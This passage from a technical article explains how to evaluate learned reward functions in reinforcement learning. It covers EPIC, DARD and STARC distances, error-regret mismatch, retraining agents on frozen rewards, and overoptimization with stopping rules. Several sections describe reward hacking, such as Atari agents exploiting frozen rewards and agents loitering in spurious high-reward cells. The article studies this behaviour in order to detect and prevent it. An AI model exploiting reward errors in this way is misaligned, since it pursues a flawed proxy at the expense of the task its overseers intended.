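| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The two AIRL rewards, the only ones learned from demonstrations alone, did badly. The second has distances above 0.71, so its correlation with the true reward is negative, between about −0.2 and −0.7. Yet the policies trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as the agent trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made, but not on the ones a new agent makes while learning.

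The Mirage reward is hand-built to defeat the test. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random agents rarely reach that spot and the expert almost never does, so with coverage from either, this disastrous reward scores better than any reward fitted to data. Only coverage from the mixture, which goes round the wall and then wanders, revealed the difference. Demonstrations alone are therefore the worst coverage for testing a reward learned from them.

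More recent results suggest that the distance predicts less when the rewards are closer together. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares four systems that revise a reward function over several rounds. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within a task, the distance was almost unrelated to the agents' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on four simulated bodies. Gleave and colleagues' rewards were much easier to rank because they ranged from nearly perfect to worse than unrelated. The newer comparison also used transitions from a competent policy, so it may have missed differences on other transitions. An agent's score also depends on how easily it learns from the reward.

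Rewards learned from demonstrations often lie in the middle range. In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), the best method's distances from the true reward on four robot-arm tasks were between 0.47 and 0.54, corresponding to correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. These learned rewards are clearly better than an unrelated reward, but too far from the true one for the regret bound to be useful.

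A large distance doesn't prove harm, either. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits separate rewards to different ways of doing a task. When a robot arm has to reach a target, the true reward depends on the fingertip, not on how the arm bends, while each learned reward is higher for one way of bending it. This difference puts each learned reward far from the true one, and taking the highest learned reward at every point reduces the distance.

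### Leaving out impossible moves

EPIC averages over every pair of states, including pairs that no action connects. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10×10 grid has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 moves. A learned reward's outputs for the other pairs are guesses, and EPIC uses them in its correction for every possible move.

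Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the independent draws with a model of the environment. Their distance, DARD, uses the correction

E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)],

where S′ is a state the agent could reach from s in one step and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The correction still removes shaping, and the distance is again computed from the correlation. The last term can still include a few impossible moves, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but they are at least between nearby states.

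In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Wulfe and colleagues fitted a reward to a shaped version of the true one. With random coverage, the fitted reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 by EPIC but 0.03 by DARD. Agents trained on the fitted reward scored 12.0, against 9.6 for those trained on the true reward, so the fitted reward was better to train on despite its large EPIC distance. Agents trained on the true reward with the same shaping added by hand also scored 12.0, so the shaping accounts for the whole gain.

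On a simulated robot arm, DARD ranked two learned rewards correctly, while EPIC ranked them in the wrong order. But DARD's distances were 0.050 and 0.064, while the agents scored 82 and 33, so a small difference in distance can correspond to a large difference in performance. Another drawback is that DARD, unlike EPIC, assumes the dynamics will stay about the same after the test.

DARD's main weakness is that it handles smooth rewards poorly. If a reward depends only on where a step ends, DARD's correction subtracts the average reward of the steps the agent could have taken instead. When time steps are short and the reward is smooth, such as the negative distance to the goal, those alternatives all have nearly the same reward. Suppose the true reward varies by about 0.3 across the whole room but by only 0.01 among the alternatives at any one point, and the learned reward adds an independent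 error of about 0.05 to each transition. Before the correction, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.99 and the distance between them is 0.08. After the correction, the true reward varies by only 0.01 while the error is still 0.05, so the correlation drops to about 0.2 and the distance rises to 0.63. Wulfe and colleagues therefore recommend DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards.

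### Bounding regret from both sides

Neither distance has a guarantee in the other direction, that rewards far apart must lead to different behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that have one. Like the other two, a STARC distance ignores differences in shaping and scale, but it also ignores differences that average out over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Every policy then has the same expected reward whether landing in A gives 2 and landing in B gives 0, or landing in either gives 1, but EPIC treats these two rewards as different.

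One way to do this uses the value function V of any fixed policy, such as acting at random:

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

The average includes only the next states that the action can lead to, so it excludes impossible moves. The user then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

Consider all pairs of policies in which the learned reward scores the second at least as high as the first, and let the *worst-case loss* be the largest amount of true return that anyone could lose by switching from the first to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that

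L × range × d ≤ worst-case loss ≤ U × range × d,

where d is the STARC distance, the range is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, and L and U are positive constants. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

This loss is broader than regret, which only compares best policies. In the three rooms, acting at random is worth 2 from anywhere under the true reward, so the correction is −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, the same as EPIC's. The swapped reward has a distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Its regret is zero, but it ranks always going to C above always going to B, and anyone who switched from B to C because of that ranking would lose 2 out of a range of 4. This loss is the right measure if a learner may stop before it finds the best policy, but it is too strict for someone who only needs the best policy.

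The constants also depend on the environment, so a given distance can mean a small loss in one task and a large one in another. In 49,152 comparisons between random rewards in random environments with 32 states, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret between best policies, against 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. However, this improvement was measured in environments where the value function is easy to compute.

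In larger environments a network has to estimate it, and Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this brings back much of the work that direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The estimates can also be poor. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, though the correct distance is 0. They estimated 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but without the shaped copy as a reference, nobody could tell that a distance of 0.90 means two rewards are equivalent. Anyone who estimates a STARC distance by sampling should include such a copy.

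### Low test error and high regret

A more common test is to hold out some transitions and measure the learned reward's average error on them. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low error of this kind ensures low regret. They say there is an *error-regret mismatch* when a reward has a low average error on the data distribution but its best policy has high regret. A distribution is *safe* for a chosen error and regret if no reward within that error can lead to that much regret.

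Their positive theorem is that if the data distribution gives every state and action some probability, there is an error small enough to make it safe. A simple version follows from the guarantee based on the largest error. If the average error is ε and the rarest state and action has probability p, no single error can exceed ε/p, so the regret is at most

2ε / (p(1 − γ)).

The term p makes a useful guarantee hard to obtain. With a million equally common pairs of state and action, a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the average error would have to be below 0.00000005 to guarantee losing less than a tenth of the highest possible return. Real data are never spread so evenly, which makes the requirement even stricter.

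By the negative theorem, for any error the user will accept, a data distribution is unsafe if the states and actions of some bad policy are rare enough in it. In the corridor, suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the robot 1 for each step it stays in the storeroom. Staying there forever is worth 10, so a robot that starts in the first cell heads for the storeroom, for a learned return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and loses all 0.729 of its true return. The average error is 0.01 if 1% of the test steps take place in the storeroom and 0.001 if only 0.1% do, but the regret is the same in both cases.

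Collecting different data may not solve this. If there are a hundred separate storerooms, at least one must have 1% of the data or less, so an error of this size could occur there while the average error stays within 0.01. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe in such environments. They also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy.

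In a summary of the work, Lukas Fluri stresses that the analysis is worst-case. A single adversarial reward makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely a fitting procedure is to produce it, and neural networks often do better than the worst case. It is still unclear how far these mismatches explain failures in practice. A smoothness penalty would probably prevent an isolated spike in a storeroom whose neighbours have low rewards, but it would not prevent a steady trend from continuing past the data, like the ramp in the five-position example.

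### Looking inside the reward

An experimenter can also examine how a learned reward computes its values. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this in a gridworld where the agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions, so, unlike in IRL, the network learned from correct labels.

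The first test measured how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. The true reward depends on where the goal was before the move, but the network responded almost only to the image after it. This suggested that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not, a shortcut that works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Images made by hand confirmed this. The output was close to 1 with no goal block, close to 0 with two goal blocks and the agent standing on one, and strongly negative with many blocks.

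Michaud and colleagues then trained agents in a new gridworld with goals in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, instead of 1 and 0. Agents trained on it still did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still gave more reward than anything else the agent could do.

This result shows that a learned reward with the wrong values, or even the wrong features, can be acceptable in an environment where the ordering is preserved. It also shows that a large change in output is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. The shortcut can still fail in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would then give 1 for an empty grid, so the agent would destroy the goals and earn a true return of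 zero.

Their results on Atari games are harder to interpret. In Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score shown on the screen, and it became much noisier when the researchers removed the score display. The return of agents trained on it fell from 712 to 540, but the return of agents trained on the true reward fell further, from 1,746 to 934. In Breakout, the learned reward mostly followed the ball, and its output didn't change when the score disappeared, but the return of agents trained on it still fell from 142 to 90. Removing the display therefore seems to have affected the agents themselves, so the drop in Seaquest can't be attributed to the learned reward's reliance on the score.

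Inspecting the learned reward is therefore more useful for choosing which changes to test than for predicting their effect. In the gridworld, pixel sensitivities alone would not have shown whether the shortcut mattered, but they led the researchers to try an image with no goal in it. A single evaluation of the reward on that image exposed the danger.

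## Training a new agent on the frozen reward

Distances between rewards only roughly predict how a new agent will behave, so the more direct test is to train one:

1. Freeze the learned reward, including any running average that rescales its output.
2. Create a new agent with random initial weights, no stored experience and no access to the demonstrations.
3. Train it on the frozen reward alone, in the environment of the demonstrations. Record both its learned return and its true return during training, but never show it the true reward.
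4. Compare its final true return with the expert's, and with that of an agent trained on the true reward by the same algorithm.
5. Repeat with several agents per reward, and with several rewards fitted from different seeds.

Training five agents on one reward shows how much the results depend on luck in training, but all five share any flaw in that reward, so repeating the reward learning matters too. It also helps to plot every run, not just the average. In an experiment with a frozen reward model, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes one run in which the agent's predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while its true performance collapsed. No other run failed so badly, so the average hardly changed.

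If a new agent does badly, comparing its return under the learned reward with the expert's shows whether the problem is the reward or the learner. If the agent's return is higher, the learned reward wrongly ranks it above the expert. If it is lower, the agent didn't find the best behaviour under the learned reward, and the problem may just be that the reward is hard to learn from.

### Why the original agent's score is not enough

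Most methods train an agent, here called the original agent, while they fit the reward. If the reward at some stage is too high in one corner of a building, the original agent goes there, its runs enter the training data, and the next update lowers the reward in that corner. By the end, the original agent has learned from a long series of rewards, each corrected in the places the agent had just visited. A new agent learns only from the last reward in the series and explores in a different order, so it may find a place the original agent never visited where the reward is still too high. The original agent's success therefore does not show that the frozen reward can train another agent.

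Adversarial methods have the further problem that the classifier's output is arbitrary outside the data from the expert and the current policy, as *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out. In the maze experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the AIRL rewards worked for the original agents but not for new ones.

Many papers still report only the original agent's score, but *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains a new agent on the recovered reward and scores it in the original environment.

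### Better original agents, worse new ones

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied this gap in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using the half-cheetah, a simulated body whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. They fitted each learned reward to 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, and used the true reward to label which clip in each pair was preferred. The clips came from the original agent, which trained on the latest version of the learned reward between rounds of comparisons.

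The researchers varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps without changing the number of comparisons. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, using the original agent's algorithm and settings. When the original agents trained for longer, they achieved a higher true return but the new agents achieved a lower one, so choosing the training length by the original agent's score would have selected the worst rewards for retraining.

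McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause is the range of behavior the clips cover. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed an agent that already ran well, while with 1 million they were spread more evenly from poor to good running. A reward fitted mostly to good running may give poor guidance to a new agent that can't run yet.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately from other possible causes. A direct test would add clips of poor running to the 8-million-step data while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. In a 10×10 grid, training the original agent for longer did not harm the new agents, even though the learned rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues think that in such a small world the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all,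 which makes a gradual decline unlikely.

### Spurious rewards and ensembles

A second experiment used a 20×20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inside room, and the original agents mostly did, so there was little data from the outside room. McKinney and colleagues solved for a near-optimal policy under each frozen reward instead of training new agents by trial and error, so any failure was due to the reward rather than to the agent's training.

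With rewards from a single network, some new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns close to zero. These failures are examples of the error-regret mismatch. The networks had produced spurious high rewards in places with little data, and where such a reward was higher than anything in the inside room, the best policy under the learned reward was to go and collect it.

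The researchers then used an *ensemble* of five networks. They fitted each network to its own random resample of the comparisons, put the outputs on a common scale and averaged them. With this ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents' scores hardly changed, so testing only those agents would not have shown the improvement.

Averaging works because the networks tend to make different mistakes away from the data. Suppose each network's errors in 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is about 2.7 on average. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the largest error to about 1.2, so a false peak is much less likely to exceed the rewards in the inside room.

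The benefit disappears if the networks make the same mistake. Five straight lines fitted to slightly different data from positions 1 to 4 of the stopping example would all give position 5 a reward of about 12, and so would their average. An ensemble is therefore good at removing erratic peaks but can't remove a smooth trend that all its members share. A strong smoothness penalty may make this worse by pushing the members towards the same simple shape.

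### Frozen rewards in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier retraining test on nine video games. The researchers learned rewards from up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips, mostly answered by a program that used the game's score. They also gave the original agents expert demonstrations. They then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

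The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, although a finished reward was expected to make learning easier than one that keeps changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The learned return rose sharply in those games while the true score fell, so the agents were optimising the reward successfully, but the reward was wrong. Yet the learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge had matched the true reward well on the successful original agent's play.

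Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen rewards. When comparisons continued during training, the judge could penalize a loophole as soon as the agent began to use it. This is a good reason not to freeze the reward if a user can keep collecting feedback.

A failed new agent's runs can also help repair the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a reward written by a person. They then collect comparisons between its runs and those of a safer reference policy, and use them to fit a correction to the reward. When the original reward ranks two runs wrongly, the correction could raise the better run's reward or lower the worse one's, and their method favours lowering. This suits rewards that are too high in places the data didn't cover. Testing the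 repaired reward requires another new agent, because the previous agent's runs were used to fit the correction.

### Retraining on rewards from demonstrations

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) learned rewards from a single expert demonstration, whereas McKinney and colleagues used comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues used comparisons supplemented by demonstrations. The f-IRL method alternates between training an agent on the current reward and adjusting the reward so that the agent visits each state about as often as the expert does. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on the final rewards. The table shows true returns as a share of the expert's, with f-IRL averaged over its three versions.

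| Body | f-IRL, original agent | f-IRL, new agent | Maximum entropy IRL, original agent | Maximum entropy IRL, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The new agents did about as well as the original ones or better, so retraining can work even with one demonstration. This is probably because the fitting used the learning agent's own runs, including its poor early ones, and so covered bad behaviour as well as the good behaviour in the demonstration. The half-cheetah result is the clearest evidence, because on the other bodies a reward that merely favours longer runs might have helped.

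Ni and colleagues argue that adversarial rewards can't train a new agent, because each one is meant only to guide the policy's next update. The AIRL reward they tested failed on the half-cheetah, where the new agent scored −0.03, but the original agent had scored only 0.19, so the reward may have been badly fitted.

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking of methods with real demonstrations. They fitted rewards to the voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, on a map of 14,206 hexagonal cells. Since nobody knows the true reward, they measured how often a new agent reached its goal within 512 moves.

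| Reward | New agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 9% |
| Linear, maximum entropy IRL | 18%, after a peak of 39% |
| Network, simplified AIRL | 59% |
| Network, adjusted to each ship | 59% |
| AIRL's state-only term g | 81% |
| Frozen classifier from adversarial imitation | 62% |

With the reward adjusted to each ship, the original agent reached the goal on only 4% of voyages. New agents trained on the same reward did much better, so it would have been a mistake to reject the reward because of the original agent's result.

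Reaching the goal is an easy test, though. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used a planning algorithm to compute routes from the rewards, the linear reward's routes strayed about 46 km from the ships' real tracks, while those from the simplified AIRL reward strayed 947 km. The new agents trained on the network reward may have reached their goals partly because they optimised it less thoroughly than the planner did.

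### Optimising harder

The linear reward's score depends heavily on when training stops. New agents trained on it reached the goal on 39% of voyages at their best, then fell to 18% as they learned to loiter in high-reward cells instead of finishing. A single final score would not show this decline, so the retraining test should continue well past the point where the agent first looks good and plot both returns against training steps, or against the policy's distance from the expert or from its starting point. A common measure of that distance is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart.

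If the learned reward is faithful, both returns should rise and then level off. If it extrapolates wrongly, the true return should fall while the learned return keeps rising. The stopping example shows the difference. The true rewards for positions 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 6, 10 and −20, and the learned ramp gives 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Suppose the barrier is gone, and the agent initially chooses position 5 once in a thousand tries and the other four equally often. Training with strength β multiplies each probability by exp(β × learned reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The last column uses a corrected ramp that gives position 5 a reward of 0.

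| Strength β | Learned return, ramp | True return, ramp | True return, corrected ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 10.8 | −8.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | −19.1 | 10.0 |

Up to a strength of 0.5, the ramp looks almost as good as the corrected version. The expert's return under the ramp is 9, and an agent can exceed that only by sometimes choosing position 5. Marking the expert's learned return on the plot is therefore useful, because above that line the agent's behavior earns more learned reward than the demonstrations.

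The true return can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The shape of this curve depends on where the learned reward is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated such curves for language models with different errors in the reward. When the reward was wrong about the outputs it should rate highest, performance could look acceptable close to the starting policy but collapsed further away. A reward that ranked the best outputs accurately was enough to guide training well.

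A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the surrogate reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, even though the KL divergence was still only about 0.007. That surrogate wasn't learned from demonstrations, but the example shows how early accuracy can start to fall.

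### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how common such declines are in small simulated environments. They blended random rewards to make pairs of true and surrogate rewards, then optimised the surrogate with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Rewards fitted to data have different errors from random blends, so this figure is not an estimate of the risk for a learned reward.

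The paper's explanation is geometric. As in the guarantee based on the largest error, a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, but now with later steps discounted. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. While the policy is inside the solid, this also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true return.

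This leads to a rule for stopping. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the learned and true rewards, and φ the angle between the policy's next move and the learned reward. The angle between the move and the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true return is certain to rise if φ + θ is less than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

(gain in learned return) / (change in the frequencies) < sin θ × ‖R̂‖,

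where ‖R̂‖ is the length of the learned reward after removing the parts that can't affect how it ranks policies.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline, but it stopped training so early that it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires an upper limit on θ, which demonstrations alone don't provide. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, but a realistic limit may allow little training. The learned robot-arm rewards discussed earlier had EPIC correlations with the true reward of about 0.4 to 0.6. If the angles here were similar, θ would be between 53° and 66°, and training would have to stop once the learned return's rate of increase fell below 80% to 92% of the fastest possible rate.

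For rewards fitted to comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of data. In their model, a language model chooses among responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly

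σ√(2 min(K, log M)).

The K term applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate on rare, excellent responses. The log M term applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the agent can't do better than choose the best of those. Once K reaches about log M, moving the policy further from its starting point brings no more benefit and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

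Aouad and colleagues tested this with a large model as the true reward and smaller models as learned ones, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. The results support slow growth with more data but give little reason to prefer either formula.

The formula doesn't carry over directly to a smooth reward learned from demonstrations. There are no comparisons to count, and the model behind the formula assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about the others, whereas a smooth reward assumes that similar behaviour deserves similar rewards. An agent can safely go further than the formula suggests if that assumption of similarity is correct, but the decline can begin sooner if it is wrong, as with the ramp.

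In a benchmark, an experimenter can track the true return and stop training when it peaks. A user without the true reward could stop at the peak only by chance, so a retraining result should include both the peak and the final score.

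## Changing the starting points, the goals or the dynamics

An agent retrained in the environment of the demonstrations can usually do well by staying near the expert's route, where the data give the most information about the reward. It loses this advantage when conditions change. From a new starting point, the agent has to cross states the expert never visited to reach that route. With a new goal, the route leads to the wrong place. With new dynamics, the same action has a different effect, so copying the expert can be wrong even in a state the expert visited often. The agent then depends on whatever reward the fitting procedure assigned where it had no data.

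### New starting points

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, examined the rewards that maximum entropy methods assign in those places. In their simplest task, a point has five steps to reach a goal in the centre of a square, and there is one demonstration from each corner. The reward AIRL learns for this task is high along the demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low everywhere else.

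The reason is in the loss that maximum entropy methods minimise:

−E[R(τ_E)] + log Z,

where τ_E is a demonstrated run and Z adds up exp(R(τ)) over all possible runs. The first term pushes up the reward of the demonstrations, and the second pushes down the reward of everything else. A flexible network can do both by raising the reward only where the expert went. Nothing in the loss requires the reward to rise gradually towards the paths from outside, so between the arms of the X the reward is smooth only because it is flat.

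BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy it produces, using two nested steps:

1. The agent explores and makes one update to its policy to increase its return under the current reward.
2. The procedure compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, using the loss (π(s) − a)². It then works backwards through the agent's update to find how a different reward would have lowered this loss, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

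The reward affects the loss only through the states the agent visited in the first step. Fitting therefore shapes the reward wherever the agent explores, including places the expert never went. In the square, this produced a bowl-shaped reward that improves towards the centre from every side.

Szot and colleagues then froze each reward and trained new agents on it for 5 million steps, either from the old starting points or from new ones that didn't overlap with them. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of a run, averaged over three agents. Guided cost learning is an earlier maximum entropy method that estimates Z from samples.

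| Learned reward | Original agent | New agent, old starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy, exact Z | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

AIRL and f-IRL pass the retraining test in unchanged conditions and then do much worse from new starts. But AIRL's average of 0.53 has a large reported spread of 0.78. Szot and colleagues call this a standard error, which can't be right if it describes the three agents, because the standard error of three non-negative numbers can't exceed their average. If it is their standard deviation, one agent must have ended at about 1.4 and the other two below 0.2, so those two would have come fairly close to the goal on the X-shaped reward.

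A follow-up run supports this reading. When Szot and colleagues trained on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, agents beginning at the new starts reached 0.08, the same as those beginning at the old ones. All four arms of the X meet at the goal, so the highest reward was already in nearly the right place, but the reward lacked a slope to lead the agents there. Szot and colleagues attribute the small remaining gap between AIRL's 0.08 and BC-IRL's 0.04 to the position of the highest reward, which is 0.04 from the centre for AIRL and 0.02 for BC-IRL.

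### Bad guidance or wrong aim

The follow-up suggests a general test, which is to train the agent for longer on the frozen learned reward. The true return that an agent loses by training on a learned reward is the reward's regret plus the agent's shortfall from the reward's best policy. Longer training can remove the shortfall but not the regret, because the reward stays fixed. If the loss disappears, the reward's best policy was good but the reward made it hard to learn. A loss that remains after the agent has found that policy means the policy itself is suboptimal under the true reward.

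In practice nobody knows when the agent has found the best policy, so both returns matter:

| Learned return with longer training | True return | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Guidance: train longer, or add a potential |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Aim: the reward needs correcting |
| Flat | Flat | Undecided: the agent may be stuck, or may have finished |

The undecided case needs the same comparison of learned returns as in unchanged conditions. There may be no expert run from a new start to compare with, but a user can produce good behaviour by steering the agent by hand, using a planner, or beginning some runs next to the goal. If that behaviour has a higher learned return than the agent's own, the agent is stuck.

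Larger tasks need more extra training. Where the reward is flat, an agent that starts at a wall and moves left or right at random needs about n² moves on average to reach a path n cells away, or 25 moves for 5 cells and 2,500 for 50. An agent that follows a slope in the reward could cover 50 cells in 50 moves. Tripling the training was enough in a task with five-step runs, but it could be far too little in a large building.

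In a harder version of the navigation task, an obstacle blocks the way, every run starts in the top right corner, and there are 100 demonstrations. BC-IRL's original agent finished at 0.08 (lower is better), but new agents trained on its frozen reward finished at 0.62 from the old starts and 0.79 from new ones. The original agent trained for 15 million steps and the new ones for only 5 million, so without a longer run we can't tell whether the reward favors the wrong behavior or the new agents just needed more time.

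Szot and colleagues also trained agents in this task on two hand-written rewards. The first rewards only reaching the goal. This is the correct objective by definition, but agents trained on it got no closer to the goal. The second rewards each step's reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, and it outperformed BC-IRL's learned reward. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the total reduction in distance, so the second reward is a potential difference with no other reward added to it. It can express the goal only because the potential isn't reset to zero at the end of a run. If a user knows where the goal is, a learned reward should have to outperform this kind of baseline, which takes one line of code.

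### New goals

In a second task, a simulated robot arm has to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations have goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests draw goals from larger cubes. The table shows success rates for new agents trained on each frozen reward and policies reused without further training.

| Side of the cube | New agent, BC-IRL reward | New agent, AIRL reward | AIRL's original policy | Copying the expert |
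|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 40 cm | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 55 cm | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The original cube takes up about half the volume of the smallest test cube, an eighth of the 40 cm cube and 5% of the 55 cm cube. AIRL's reward extrapolates well to the 40 cm cube, where it is much more useful than the policy trained alongside it. In the 55 cm cube, training on the reward is no better than reusing that policy.

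Adding more demonstrations hardly helped. Going from 5 to 100 changed the success rate in the largest cube from 0.69 to 0.76 for BC-IRL and from 0.42 to 0.38 for AIRL. (The AIRL figure for 100 demonstrations comes from a separate set of results, so it differs from the 0.34 above.) The added demonstrations all had goals in the same small cube, so they added little coverage.

When goals came from a slightly wider region that excluded the original cube, fresh agents trained on AIRL's reward succeeded every time. Agents that started from AIRL's original policy and continued training on the same reward succeeded only 5% of the time, although that policy had managed 74% without further training. Since fresh agents did so well, the drop was probably a failure of learning rather than a fault in the reward. A falling true return is therefore evidence that the reward favors the wrong behavior only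 if the learned return is rising at the same time.

### New dynamics

New dynamics cause a different problem, because a learned reward that depends on the action can encode how the old environment worked. Suppose the corridor robot is rewired so that the command "right" drives it left. If the learned reward is the expert's advantage function, "right" has a reward of 0 in every cell, and any other command has a reward between −0.19 and −0.07. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep sending "right", which drives the robot to the wall farthest from the dock and loses all 0.729 of its true return. With a reward for being in the dock, the robot would learn to send "left".

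Fu and colleagues explain the general case by writing such a reward as

r̂(s,a) = r(s) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s,a) is the state that action a led to in the old environment. There, the potentials cancel along every run, as the shaping theorem requires. In a new environment the agent arrives somewhere else, so the potential it gains on one step no longer matches the potential it loses on the next.

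Shaping computed from the state the agent actually reaches still cancels under any dynamics. A state-only reward plus this kind of shaping is therefore a counterexample to the same paper's theorem that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. The practical advice still holds, though, because nothing requires a network that takes the action as input to separate the two kinds of shaping.

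Fu and colleagues tested this in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward is 1 for any action taken in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered an advantage function when the reward could also depend on the action. They then replaced the transition probabilities with new random ones. The best policy under the state-only reward was still optimal, while the policy from the action-dependent reward was only slightly better than acting at random. They computed these policies by value iteration, which solves small problems almost exactly, so the poor result came from the learned reward and more training of the policy would not have helped.

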